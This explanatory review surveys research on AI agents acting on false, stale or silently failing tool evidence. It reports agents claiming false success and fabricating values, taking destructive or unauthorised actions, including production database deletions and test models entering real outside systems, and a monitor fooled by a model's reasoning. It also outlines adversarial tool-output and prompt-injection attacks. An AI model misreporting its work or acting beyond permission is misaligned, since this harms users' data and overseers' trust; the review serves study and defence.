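An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both halves correctly, which prevents it from scoring well through suspicion alone. If an agent acted with probability $p$ whatever it read, it would get both halves right with a probability of at most

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Thirty of the pairs involve conflicting evidence. In some, a tool result contradicts the user. For example, the user might mention a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists for 3 pm. In others, two tool results contradict each other. One task asks for a briefing on a policy document that should be the approved 2024 version. The document's data gives 2024, but the registry lists the approved version as 2025. The agent has no other source to check and should tell the user about the mismatch.

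This was the hardest of the benchmark's eight categories. The 17 models averaged 28%, barely above what an agent could score by acting at random. The last column of the table covers only pairs in which the agent had completed the ordinary half correctly.

| Model | Score, conflicting evidence | Score, all categories | Stopped at a conflict, if it could do the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 59.4% | 52.5% |
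| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 59.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 52.5% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.7% | 53.4% | 31.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.7% | 33.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.4% | 40.6% | 22.2% |

With 30 pairs and one run each, a single pair changes a model's score by more than three percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. All of these models are older than the ones in the instruction-file studies. The agents' success rate on the ordinary halves of these pairs was on average 43 percentage points higher than the rate at which they stopped at the conflicts, so the low scores don't come from an inability to do the tasks.

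For the three categories where the problem appears only in a tool's output, including conflicting evidence, Liu and colleagues identified when it became visible in each run. In 74% of the failed runs, the agent had received the output that revealed the problem and carried on. In 23% it never reached that output, and in the rest it acted before the problem could have become visible.

A check that covers only part of the data can give an agent false confidence. In one test, a health assistant had to explain two peaks in a user's heart rate using location and symptom records. The location record put the user in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models examined questioned this. Some called a verification tool that compared only the times of the entries, and Gemini 3 Flash took the tool's approval as proof that the data were sound, including the locations. However,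 7 km in ten minutes is an ordinary speed for a car, so a model that suggested the user was travelling gave a reasonable explanation, even though the test counts that answer as a failure.

Agents also didn't stop more readily when the stakes were higher. Across all categories, they correctly handled the faulty version of 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

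A user's complaint can create the same kind of deadlock. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that received feedback falsely blaming their correct work for a later problem. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the agents had no access to the facts that would have settled the question. The safe response was to leave the work unchanged and ask for those facts. In the worst condition, agents damaged the work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to admit the supposed mistake and then act on it, while stronger ones often damaged the work even after finding the evidence that supported it. An agent should defer to the user about what to build, but check the user's guess about what caused a fault.

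Telling agents to be careful can help or harm, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues added instructions requiring the agent to verify the request, look for contradictions in tool results and stop if any check failed. Across all categories, the score for complete pairs rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which already stopped often. Claude Opus 4.7 handled more of the faulty tasks correctly (92.9%, up from 79.0%), but its success on ordinary tasks dropped from 76.1% to 56.4%.

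## Do agents notice that an earlier tool result was wrong?

An agent that has accepted a false result can still recover if a later result contradicts it. Changing one's mind in this way is called belief revision. Suppose an old inventory page tells an agent that the orders service runs on server A, and the agent writes a cleanup script for that server. A later command shows the service running on server B. To recover, the agent has to do three things:

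1. notice that the two results can't both be true
2. work out which one is false and stop relying on it
3. find what it has already built on the false result, here the cleanup script, and redo it

Making an agent more willing to change its mind is not enough, because it can also give up a true belief when a tool returns a false result. *ToolGate* (2026) measured this in agents that answer questions about images. When the agent's answer was right before a tool call and the tool returned something wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) concludes that the same process lets tool results correct weak beliefs and overwrite correct ones.

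### One false result in a successful run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 ICML paper, directly tests whether agents revise their beliefs. The researchers took runs in which an agent had correctly answered a HotpotQA question and replaced one tool result that the answer depended on. The agent then continued from that point with tools that returned true results. The study covered six kinds of change, three models and 3,175 altered runs.

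The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of its runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%, though both are old models. In 54.8% of the judged runs, or about five in eight of those that recovered, the agent reached the right answer without ever saying that earlier evidence had been wrong. Agents often noticed a missing or obviously irrelevant result but usually missed a fluent false one.

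An agent that recovers silently may not have revised anything. It may have ignored the false passage or answered from its training, as GPT-4o often did in the earlier HotpotQA experiment when its searches returned nothing. The 87.5% therefore probably overstates how often these agents corrected a false belief.

The test is also milder than tests in which an agent takes actions, because believing a false passage for five steps does no harm if the final answer is right. An agent that deletes a backup at step 4 can't restore it when it learns the truth at step 7. After the change, the tools returned only true results, so any further search could correct the agent. In EnvTrustBench, by contrast, an agent could finish the task without seeing anything that contradicted the false claim.

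When an agent recovers from a false tool result without saying so, the log shows the false result and then a right answer, but not where the agent corrected itself. An engineer who reads the log may not learn that the tool is returning false data, and the next agent to use that tool may not recover. The false result may also remain in a note or file that the agent wrote before it recovered.

### Agents respond to error messages more than to wrong values

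Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from whether they recovered from it. The agents worked through 24 tasks in simulated services such as a file system, a travel site and a trading account, and in most runs one tool call went wrong. Three of the four types of fault (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an explicit error. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the harness altered the result, for example by shifting a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, using versions of each with and without extended reasoning.

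Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials without a fault, partly because the simulated services produce genuine errors of their own. Compared with those trials, an explicit error raised the rate by about 64 percentage points and a wrong value by 32. A language model classified the agents' reactions and agreed with a human on 85.9% of the trials both had classified.

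The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their plans 10.4 points more often. Both recovered about equally often. Prompting the agent to check each result did not change how often it noticed a fault.

The wrong values did not clearly lower the share of tasks that ended in the right state. But Kraishan changed what the agent read only once and did not change the underlying data. Because that data was still correct, the agent could often finish as usual.

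Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, found much more damage. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks that chain together simulated tools, and they gave nine models each task with and without faults. A fault was either explicit, such as a "404 not found" error, or implicit, meaning a well-formed response with wrong content. It either affected one call or lasted for the whole run. The table shows the share of tasks completed when the fault affected one call, so calling the tool again would have solved the problem. "Warned" means that the prompt included a warning that tools might fail and instructions for recovering.

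| Model | No fault | Error message | Error message, warned | Wrong value | Wrong value, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 75.5% | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 65.3% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.8% | 60.0% | 66.3% | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5% | 36.5% | 44.3% | 9.5% | 9.3% |

Zhu and colleagues also counted how often agents that encountered a fault responded suitably, by retrying, switching to another tool or stopping if there was no alternative. With the warning, the nine models did so for 81% of errors that affected only one call, but for only about 28% of wrong values that affected only one call. When the faults were lasting, the rates were 38% for errors and about 18% for wrong values.

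Retrying a call is easy, so the low scores suggest that the agents saw no reason to retry. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) supports this explanation. Most failures turned into successes when the agents received a brief description of what was wrong with the tools.

A wrong value can also spread to later steps. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), agents never passed an error message as an argument to a later tool call, but after an implicit failure they passed on the wrong value in 42.2% of cases. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 55.9%.

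Warning a model that a tool may be wrong seems to help most when the model can estimate the right answer itself. An early study, *Tools Fail* (2024), gave models a broken calculator, and a short warning helped them spot its mistakes. A model can estimate a sum and compare it with the calculator's result, but it usually can't estimate a customer's order status, so a wrong status looks as plausible as the right one.

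### Noticing does not always change the next action

Even when an agent has the true value in its context, a conflicting result may not affect what it does. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, altered one field of an order record in customer-service conversations and measured how unexpected the record was to Qwen3-8B, a small model. For a tool result $x$, they calculated

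$$G(x) = S_1(x) - S_0(x).$$

$S_0$ is the average surprisal per token (the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the token) when the model has only the tool's description. $S_1$ is the same average when the model also has the conversation so far. The conversation makes a true record easier to predict, so $G$ is normally negative. A contradiction should raise $G$.

When the researchers inserted a false payment identifier, $G$ rose in 30 of the 31 cases where the true identifier had already appeared in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not yet appeared. Inserting a false order status, which often contradicted only the customer's description or the shop's rules, produced no consistent change in $G$. The model's probabilities therefore reflected a conflict mainly when the correct text was already in the context.

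But the false identifier did not change the model's most likely next action in any of the 16 cases where that action had not already been almost certain. An error message changed it in 15 of 22 such cases. These measurements cover one small model's probabilities, not complete runs.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found a similar gap in complete runs. They placed the full solution to each task where the agent was likely to find it. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software bugs), the solution was a file named `solution.sh` in the working folder. In AppWorld, the list of available commands included one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often the solution's name or description appeared in the agent's context and how often the agent opened or ran it. The ranges cover gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7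 and a version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning.

| Benchmark | Agent came across the solution | Agent opened or ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% of runs | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

When Engländer and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of two of the agents after each unused discovery, it found no case in which the agent suspected that the solution was a trap or a way of cheating, and few in which the agent preferred its own approach. Most often the reasoning didn't mention the solution at all. On Terminal-Bench, the share of gpt-oss-120b runs that used the solution rose from 37% to 53% when the agent was asked, at the moment of discovery, whether anything it had observed might be relevant.

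The experiment tests belief revision only indirectly, because the solutions were useful additions to the environment rather than corrections of a false result. But a correction often reaches an agent in the same way, as a line in output it requested for another reason. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness, which it calls belief inertia: agents that work in physical or simulated spaces often overlook what the environment shows them.

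### Services that misread a request and report no error

In the experiments so far, researchers inserted the wrong results themselves. Real services also fail silently, as with the outdated calendar calls that a service accepts while ignoring a field. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies such failures in commercial APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a service. Four requests to one people-search service show the problem. The company-size field expects a range written with a comma, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees.

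| Seniority | Company size | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | not specified | 160,884 |

The service doesn't recognise `vice_president`, so its reply looks the same as if no such people existed. It ignores the company-size range written with a hyphen and returns vice presidents at companies of every size. All four replies report success.

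A single reply can't reveal such a failure, so Li and colleagues sent three requests: one without the field, one with a valid value and one with a slightly altered value. They compared the number of results and the first five entries. If the altered request returns the same results as the valid one, the service processed the altered value correctly. If it returns nothing while the valid one returns something, the service processed the value incorrectly. If its results match those of the request without the field, the service ignored the condition.

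One study scored 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Whether a bad request produced an error depended on how the service published its rules. When the machine-readable description stated the permitted values or format, all 111 bad requests produced an error, but when only a sentence for human readers stated them, 44 of 61 failed silently. In public descriptions of 2,501 APIs, only 15.2% of the parameters had any rule that a program could check.

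Monid, an intermediary that checks requests before passing them on, produced all but one of the 111 errors. The errors therefore show what such a check can do, not how vendors behave. Li and colleagues are affiliated with Monid, and the services were not a random sample.

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to 12 models. One field accepted at least 18 department names, but its description gave only one example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a name the service didn't recognise. When the description listed the accepted names in machine-readable form, this happened in none of the 89 attempts.

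In 94 complete runs, the agent ended up with zero results because of such a failure. In 41% of these runs, it told the user that nothing existed. In 12%, it invented a figure, and only these invented figures are hallucinations in the narrow sense. The agent tried another word in 11 runs, which never worked.

The agents could hardly have guessed the right word, but they could have found out that something was wrong by repeating the search without the department. That would have shown whether the service had any matching people. An agent that still can't find the right word should report that it couldn't determine the answer.

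A subtler failure also passes this check. One car-search service described its condition field as "used or new", although it also accepted a code for certified pre-owned cars. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and received plausible results for a different question.

Agents often give an answer even after a warning that a tool result may be wrong. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studied silent failures in 15 real APIs and attached warnings to suspect results. The agents' stated confidence dropped and many mentioned the warning, but 70.1% of their answers were still wrong. Many of the agents had noticed the problem but gave a number because they took the task to require one. Adding a short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" lowered the share of wrong answers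 to 18.2%.

### Agents report success that did not happen

An agent can also tell the user that it has completed a task when the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. Advani (2026) calls this "false success" in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. For example, an airline agent may tell a customer that it has refunded $686 to their card when the database contains no refund.

Advani examined 9,876 published runs from tau2-bench, a customer-service test, with models from eight families. A program had compared the final database with the correct one and marked 1,730 runs as failures. Advani sorted these by their closing messages. The agent claimed success in 616 of them (35.6% of failures and about 6% of all runs) and admitted that it had not finished in 43.5%. The rest were unclear.

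GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. In its reasoning, Qwen tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Agents claimed success in close to half of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats this check as a hypothesis for the lower rate, since the telecom tasks differ in other ways too.

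In AppWorld, some agents record "success" or "fail" in a database, and they recorded "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that had such a record. Many of these agents had read data repeatedly, changed nothing and declared the task finished. Using these records avoids having to interpret the wording of closing messages, but the data cover only two agent designs and old models such as GPT-4o.

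Having another language model read the run is a poor check. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench and scored them by the chance that a judge rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best judge scored 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. The judges rated failed runs with a confident ending as more complete than failed runs whose agents admitted the failure. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83, but when it flagged one run in ten, half of the flagged runs were false alarms.

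Agents are more likely to make false reports when a tool fails without signalling it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents worked with real files, a database and a local web server, and 6% to 26% of runs with a fault ended in a confident fabrication. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a value, or an excuse for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and agents reported the failure honestly when it did.

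A false report can also mislead other agents. If a subagent wrongly returns "column added" and the main agent receives nothing else, that claim becomes the main agent's observation.

### When someone falsifies the results on purpose

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, consider an attacker who controls what a tool returns but can't change the model or its instructions. The attacker might plant false pages for a search engine to find or add documents to a database that accepts user contributions.

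One study tested two kinds of deception. In the first, the agent had to judge whether a claim was true from ten passages, half of them false. In the second, the agent followed references between scientific papers, and the researchers added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. The agent could waste steps on the fake papers without believing anything in them. The main experiments used older models, but the researchers also tested five newer ones on about 100 cases each.

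| Model | Confident wrong verdicts | Runs that entered the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The first column excludes cases where the agent declined to give a verdict. When one passage in ten was false, the older models' rate of wrong verdicts was 40.2%, compared with 7.9% without an attack. False passages in a neutral news style misled these models more often than formal or gossipy ones, which fits the finding that agents rarely question fluent false evidence.

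Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and avoiding structural traps are independent abilities. Their table gives this limited support, because the two models with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the loop least often, but five models are too few to show whether the abilities are related. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted false content well, entered the loop in most runs, so an agent that does well on false content may still fall into structural traps.

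Under the threat model, the agent has no independent source to consult, so many of these errors are not failures to ground a verdict in evidence. Still, an agent that can't tell which passages are true should say so instead of giving a confident verdict.

These attacks differ from prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in text that the agent reads, such as a line on a web page saying to ignore the user and send a file elsewhere. That instruction is meant to replace the user's goal. In the payment-report example, a false notice that an upload address has changed misleads the agent while it is still trying to do what the user asked.

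Training a model to ignore commands in tool results, or filtering those commands out, doesn't protect against false statements, because an agent has to rely on statements in tool results to do any work. It needs to check whether a statement is true, whoever wrote it.

An instruction can also imply a factual claim. For example, "Send all reports to the new address from today" implies that the address has changed. A filter that blocks instructions might remove this notice even when it is genuine, and let through a false one that reads "The address changed today".

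## How often does misleading evidence cause failures, and what do real incidents show?

No reliable figure exists for how often misleading evidence causes agents to fail in everyday use. The closest substitutes are studies that sort failed benchmark runs by cause. A few companies and developers have also described real incidents in enough detail to show what the agent saw before it went wrong.

### How researchers sort failed runs

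In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind current models. The tasks involved websites, an operating system's command line, databases and simulated robot arms. The agents failed in 1,995 runs, and a language model assigned each failure to one of seven causes, such as poor planning or a misunderstood instruction.

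The "environment" category covers disturbances, such as a page that only partly loads, and changes the agent fails to detect, such as renamed database columns that it keeps querying by their old names. On websites, environment failures made up 11.3% of all failures and planning errors 74.9%. At the command line, the shares were 17.3% and 36.7%. The published shares imply that environment failures made up 14% to 15% of failures across all four kinds of task.

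The study doesn't report a separate share for undetected changes, so they could account for almost none of this figure or nearly all of it. In one failed run that Wang and colleagues show, the command line stopped returning any text, even for a command that should have printed "test", and an agent could hardly overlook that.

The share for misleading evidence in general could also be higher than 15%, because some cases are classified under other causes. For example, losing an early notice about file ownership when the harness truncates the agent's context is classified as a "memory limitation", and mistaking a silently failed command for a success is classified as "history error accumulation".

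The two models also differed greatly. Environment failures made up 32.5% of Claude's failures overall and 44.3% of its command-line failures. For GPT-5-mini, the published totals imply a share of only 1% to 2%. An average over the two models therefore does little to predict the share for a third model.

The labels are uncertain. Two people labelled the same 40 failed runs, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's agreement with one person was 0.84. If those 40 runs resembled the rest, only about six were environment failures, which is too few to show how reliably people or the model can identify them.

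### Why benchmark rates do not carry over to real use

The share of tasks that fail because of misleading evidence is

$$e \cdot f,$$

where $e$ is the share of tasks in which the agent meets such evidence, and $f$ is the chance that the task then fails. In EnvTrustBench $e$ is 1 by design, because every case contains a false claim, and $f$ was 83.3%. In the study of outdated instruction files, agents that used an old path failed to find the current one in only 3 of 133 runs, or about 2%.

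If one real task in 100 contains misleading evidence, the first value of $f$ gives a failure rate of 0.83%, and the second gives about 0.02%. The value of $e$ is also a guess, because logs record how often harnesses shorten outputs but not how often the missing part would have changed a decision.

The failure rates in Wang and colleagues' study also depend on its design. For the web and command-line tasks, they lengthened tasks that GPT-5-mini had always solved, which made the agents more likely to fail. Test environments also rarely include other people who edit files while the agent works.

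Reported incidents can't supply the missing rate, because people write about a deleted database but seldom about an outdated file that an agent noticed in time. Even a company with complete records can miss cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents. The review missed a group of runs that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as severe.

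### Models that explained away signs of the real internet

All four incidents happened during security tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they entered the systems of outside organisations. The false statement came from a source the models had reason to trust, and many true observations then contradicted it.

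To see how the models weighed this conflict, Anthropic showed individual tool outputs from two of the runs to separate copies of the same model and asked each copy whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The figures for an unreleased research model cover only the part of its run where it was trying to answer this question.

| How the model read the outputs | Claude Mythos 5 | Research model |
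|---|---|---|
| As signs of a real system, when shown alone | 79% | 66% |
| As signs of a real system, during the run | 1% | 31% |
| As signs of a simulation, during the run | 72% | 38% |

In the remaining cases, the models called the evidence ambiguous or didn't comment on it.

Part of the gap is reasonable. The separate copies saw none of the earlier context, and they had to answer a direct question about each output. Security tests often include realistic details, so a model that expects a simulation should need more evidence before it concludes otherwise. If the observations $o_1, \ldots, o_n$ are independent, the odds that the system is real are

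$$\frac{P(\text{real} \mid o_1, \ldots, o_n)}{P(\text{sim} \mid o_1, \ldots, o_n)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{sim})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(o_i \mid \text{real})}{P(o_i \mid \text{sim})}.$$

Suppose the prompt makes it 1,000 times as likely that the agent is in a simulation as on the real internet, and each observation is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. After ten observations the odds are about even, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

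By this rule, an observation that is more likely on the real internet than in a simulation can never be evidence for a simulation. Mythos 5 still treated several such observations as evidence for one. It took the systems' 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the environment, although the date was correct. Its expectation about the date probably came from older training data, in which case the model's own information was outdated.

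A model can't tell a good enough simulation from the real internet by ordinary observation, so it needs a test that a simulation would fail. Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation. The research model did, and found, among other things, that a security certificate matched the genuine one. But it judged that a reply arriving in 0.155 seconds was too fast to be real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

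The research model later recognised a real company's name and stopped. This may have been luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

Misreading the evidence explains only part of Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, editing the preceding output so that the system looked more clearly real. The model then wrote that the system might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45%, as before. It dropped its original route every time only when a line explicitly stated that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated route instead.

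Anthropic also paused the original run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and almost to zero after the harness first compacted the context, then rose to about 40% after the second compaction. The model's beliefs about its environment may depend on what the compaction summary keeps, but two compactions in one run are too few to show how.

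Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company was reachable from the test network and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In replays, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. Anthropic then added different pieces of evidence to see which would stop it.

| Evidence added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the company's system |
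|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A banner on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The registration record made no difference because it confirmed something the model was already treating as true. It was still unclear who was authorized to use the system, since being able to reach a system doesn't establish permission to use it.

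The models could not ask anyone for help during these runs, but they could safely stop if the harness allowed it. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model used it in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it.

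Newer models do better but still make such errors. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%.

### A correct file in the wrong folder

The clearest case of misleading evidence involves Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources such as databases and networks. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a state file. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, explains how Claude Code came to delete the site's production database:

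1. Grigorev had switched to a new laptop and left the state file on the old one. With an empty state, Terraform planned to create about a hundred resources where he expected five or six. Claude Code was running without permission prompts and had started creating them before he stopped it.
2. He told it to delete only the new duplicates, to leave production alone and to show him the list first.
3. He brought over an archive containing the real state file, and Claude Code unpacked it into the working folder. Terraform's list now described the production system.
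4. Claude Code suggested deleting everything at once with `terraform destroy`. Grigorev agreed, and the command removed the production system.

At first the evidence was partial. An empty state file means Terraform has no record of any resources, but they may still exist. The plan to create a hundred resources was a sign that something was missing.

The state file was complete and accurate by the time of the deletion, but the belief that it listed only duplicates had been out of date since Claude Code replaced the file. Terraform can list what a destroy command would remove, and that list would have included the production database. The agent could have checked the list but didn't, so this failure fits the definition of an evidence-grounding defect.

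Grigorev doesn't blame the agent. He had approved the command, but his approval was a poor check because he held the same outdated belief. He later admitted that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*). The deletion also removed the backups he was counting on, but Amazon's cloud service had kept a copy and restored it about a day later.

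### Advice from an outdated wiki

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site suffered several failures. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of four serious incidents in one week. According to Amazon, only one of the incidents it reviewed involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

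According to this account, the tool relied on a stale source and a person then acted on its answer. But Amazon doesn't say what the advice was, what the current facts were or whether the tool had access to a newer page, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool skipped an available check. Since the account says "inferred", the tool may also have drawn a wrong conclusion that wasn't on the page.

Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let one engineer's error spread further than it should have. The company has a reason to prefer this explanation, and Nolan reports that internal documents seen by two news organisations originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents". Both accounts can be true, since an outdated page can cause a mistake that weak controls then make worse.

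### Deletions that began with a guess

The deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, attracted more attention but is a weaker example of misleading evidence. The AI Incident Database dates it to 24 April 2026. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy used for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The request deleted the production data.

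Nothing in Crane's account suggests that any file or tool output showed that the volume belonged only to staging, so the agent's belief that it did was a guess by the four-question test. The agent could have looked up which environments used the volume, read Railway's documentation or asked Crane.

This guess caused a serious loss because of what the token allowed. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that it gave access to the whole account. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately.

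Crane's own evidence about the damage was incomplete. About 30 hours after the deletion, he reported that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. Railway kept other backups elsewhere, and the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Railway later recovered all the data.

The evidence for a case from July 2026 is weaker. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, retells a developer's Reddit post. According to the post, Claude Opus 5 was repairing a personal website and ran a command in Prisma, a tool for managing database layouts. The command needs the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that Prisma empties before using it. The agent gave it the production database's address instead.

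Prisma then emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from a folder of old layout changes. Two tables disappeared entirely because the folder was out of date and didn't include them, but the agent had caused the data loss by naming the wrong database. Antipov's account doesn't show whether the agent had misread a setting or assumed that the address was safe. The agent stopped and reported the loss without being asked.

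### What is an agent's own explanation worth?

Crane asked the agent why it had carried out the PocketOS deletion. It replied that it had guessed and "didn't verify", and listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence of what went wrong.

The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it made the deletion. When it wrote the apology, its context contained its instructions, the deletion and a question that implied blame. A model could write the same apology from that text whether it had guessed, misread an output or trusted a false one. The explanation is plausible because it fits the rest of Crane's account, but it adds little to it.

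In Anthropic's experiments, the models' answers depended heavily on the question. When Opus 4.7 was asked whether it had permission to access the company's system, 75% of its answers were yes. When it was asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, every answer conceded that it had none. Mythos 5's answers acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when the question described the answer as a private note.

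The reasoning a model writes during a run can also be misleading. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. One of its automated monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

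Replaying a run with one piece of evidence changed is a better test of cause, because it shows whether that evidence affects the agent's action. Anthropic did this for three of its incidents, though it sometimes had to simulate the tool outputs. For PocketOS, the full record of the run would help even without a replay, because it would show whether any output had identified the volume as production before the agent deleted it.

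## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

A safeguard can change what enters the agent's context, influence whether the model decides to check, or apply when the agent acts or afterward. Early safeguards prevent wasted work, but the environment can change again before the agent acts. A later safeguard covers such changes, though some damage may already be permanent.

| Where it acts | Safeguard | Catches | Misses | Cost |
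|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Replace outdated file text | Changes the harness can detect | Conclusions the agent has already drawn from the old text | Reprocessing all later text |
| Context | Mark shortened output | Evidence missing from a long result | Evidence the tool never found | A few lines of text |
| Context | Display the current value at the point of decision | Changes the agent has no reason to suspect | Values nobody thought to display | Someone has to know which values matter |
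| Decision to check | Instruction beside the request to read the documentation | Documented changes to a tool | Undocumented changes | Less than one extra model call per task |
| Decision to check | Sentence giving code precedence over instruction files | Outdated conventions | New rules that the code does not yet follow | One sentence |
| Moment of acting | Cancel a click if the page has changed | Almost any change to the page's structure | Changes in the last 0.13 seconds | 0.05 seconds, plus needless cancellations |
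| Moment of acting | Refuse a write if the file has changed since the agent read it | Edits that would overwrite someone else's work | Changes elsewhere that affect the decision | Redoing refused work |
| Moment of acting | Refuse a write unless stated conditions still hold | Changes that break those conditions | Conditions nobody wrote down | Writing the conditions |
| After the action | Read back the stored result | Calls that silently did the wrong thing | Effects that are already permanent | Two or three extra model calls per task |
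| After the action | Undo the action | Mistakes that someone notices | Sent emails, completed payments | An undo procedure for every tool |

### What current harnesses enforce

The four open harnesses that Sheng and colleagues inspected (Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenClaw and OpenCode) can block actions but do little to test the evidence those actions rely on. The researchers checked whether each harness separates sources that can authorise an action from ordinary claims, tracks how recent evidence is, and enforces its rules or only advises the model.

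For command output, logs and API replies, they found no support on any of the three points. No harness enforces a rule about where evidence comes from or requires the agent to verify a claim before acting on it.

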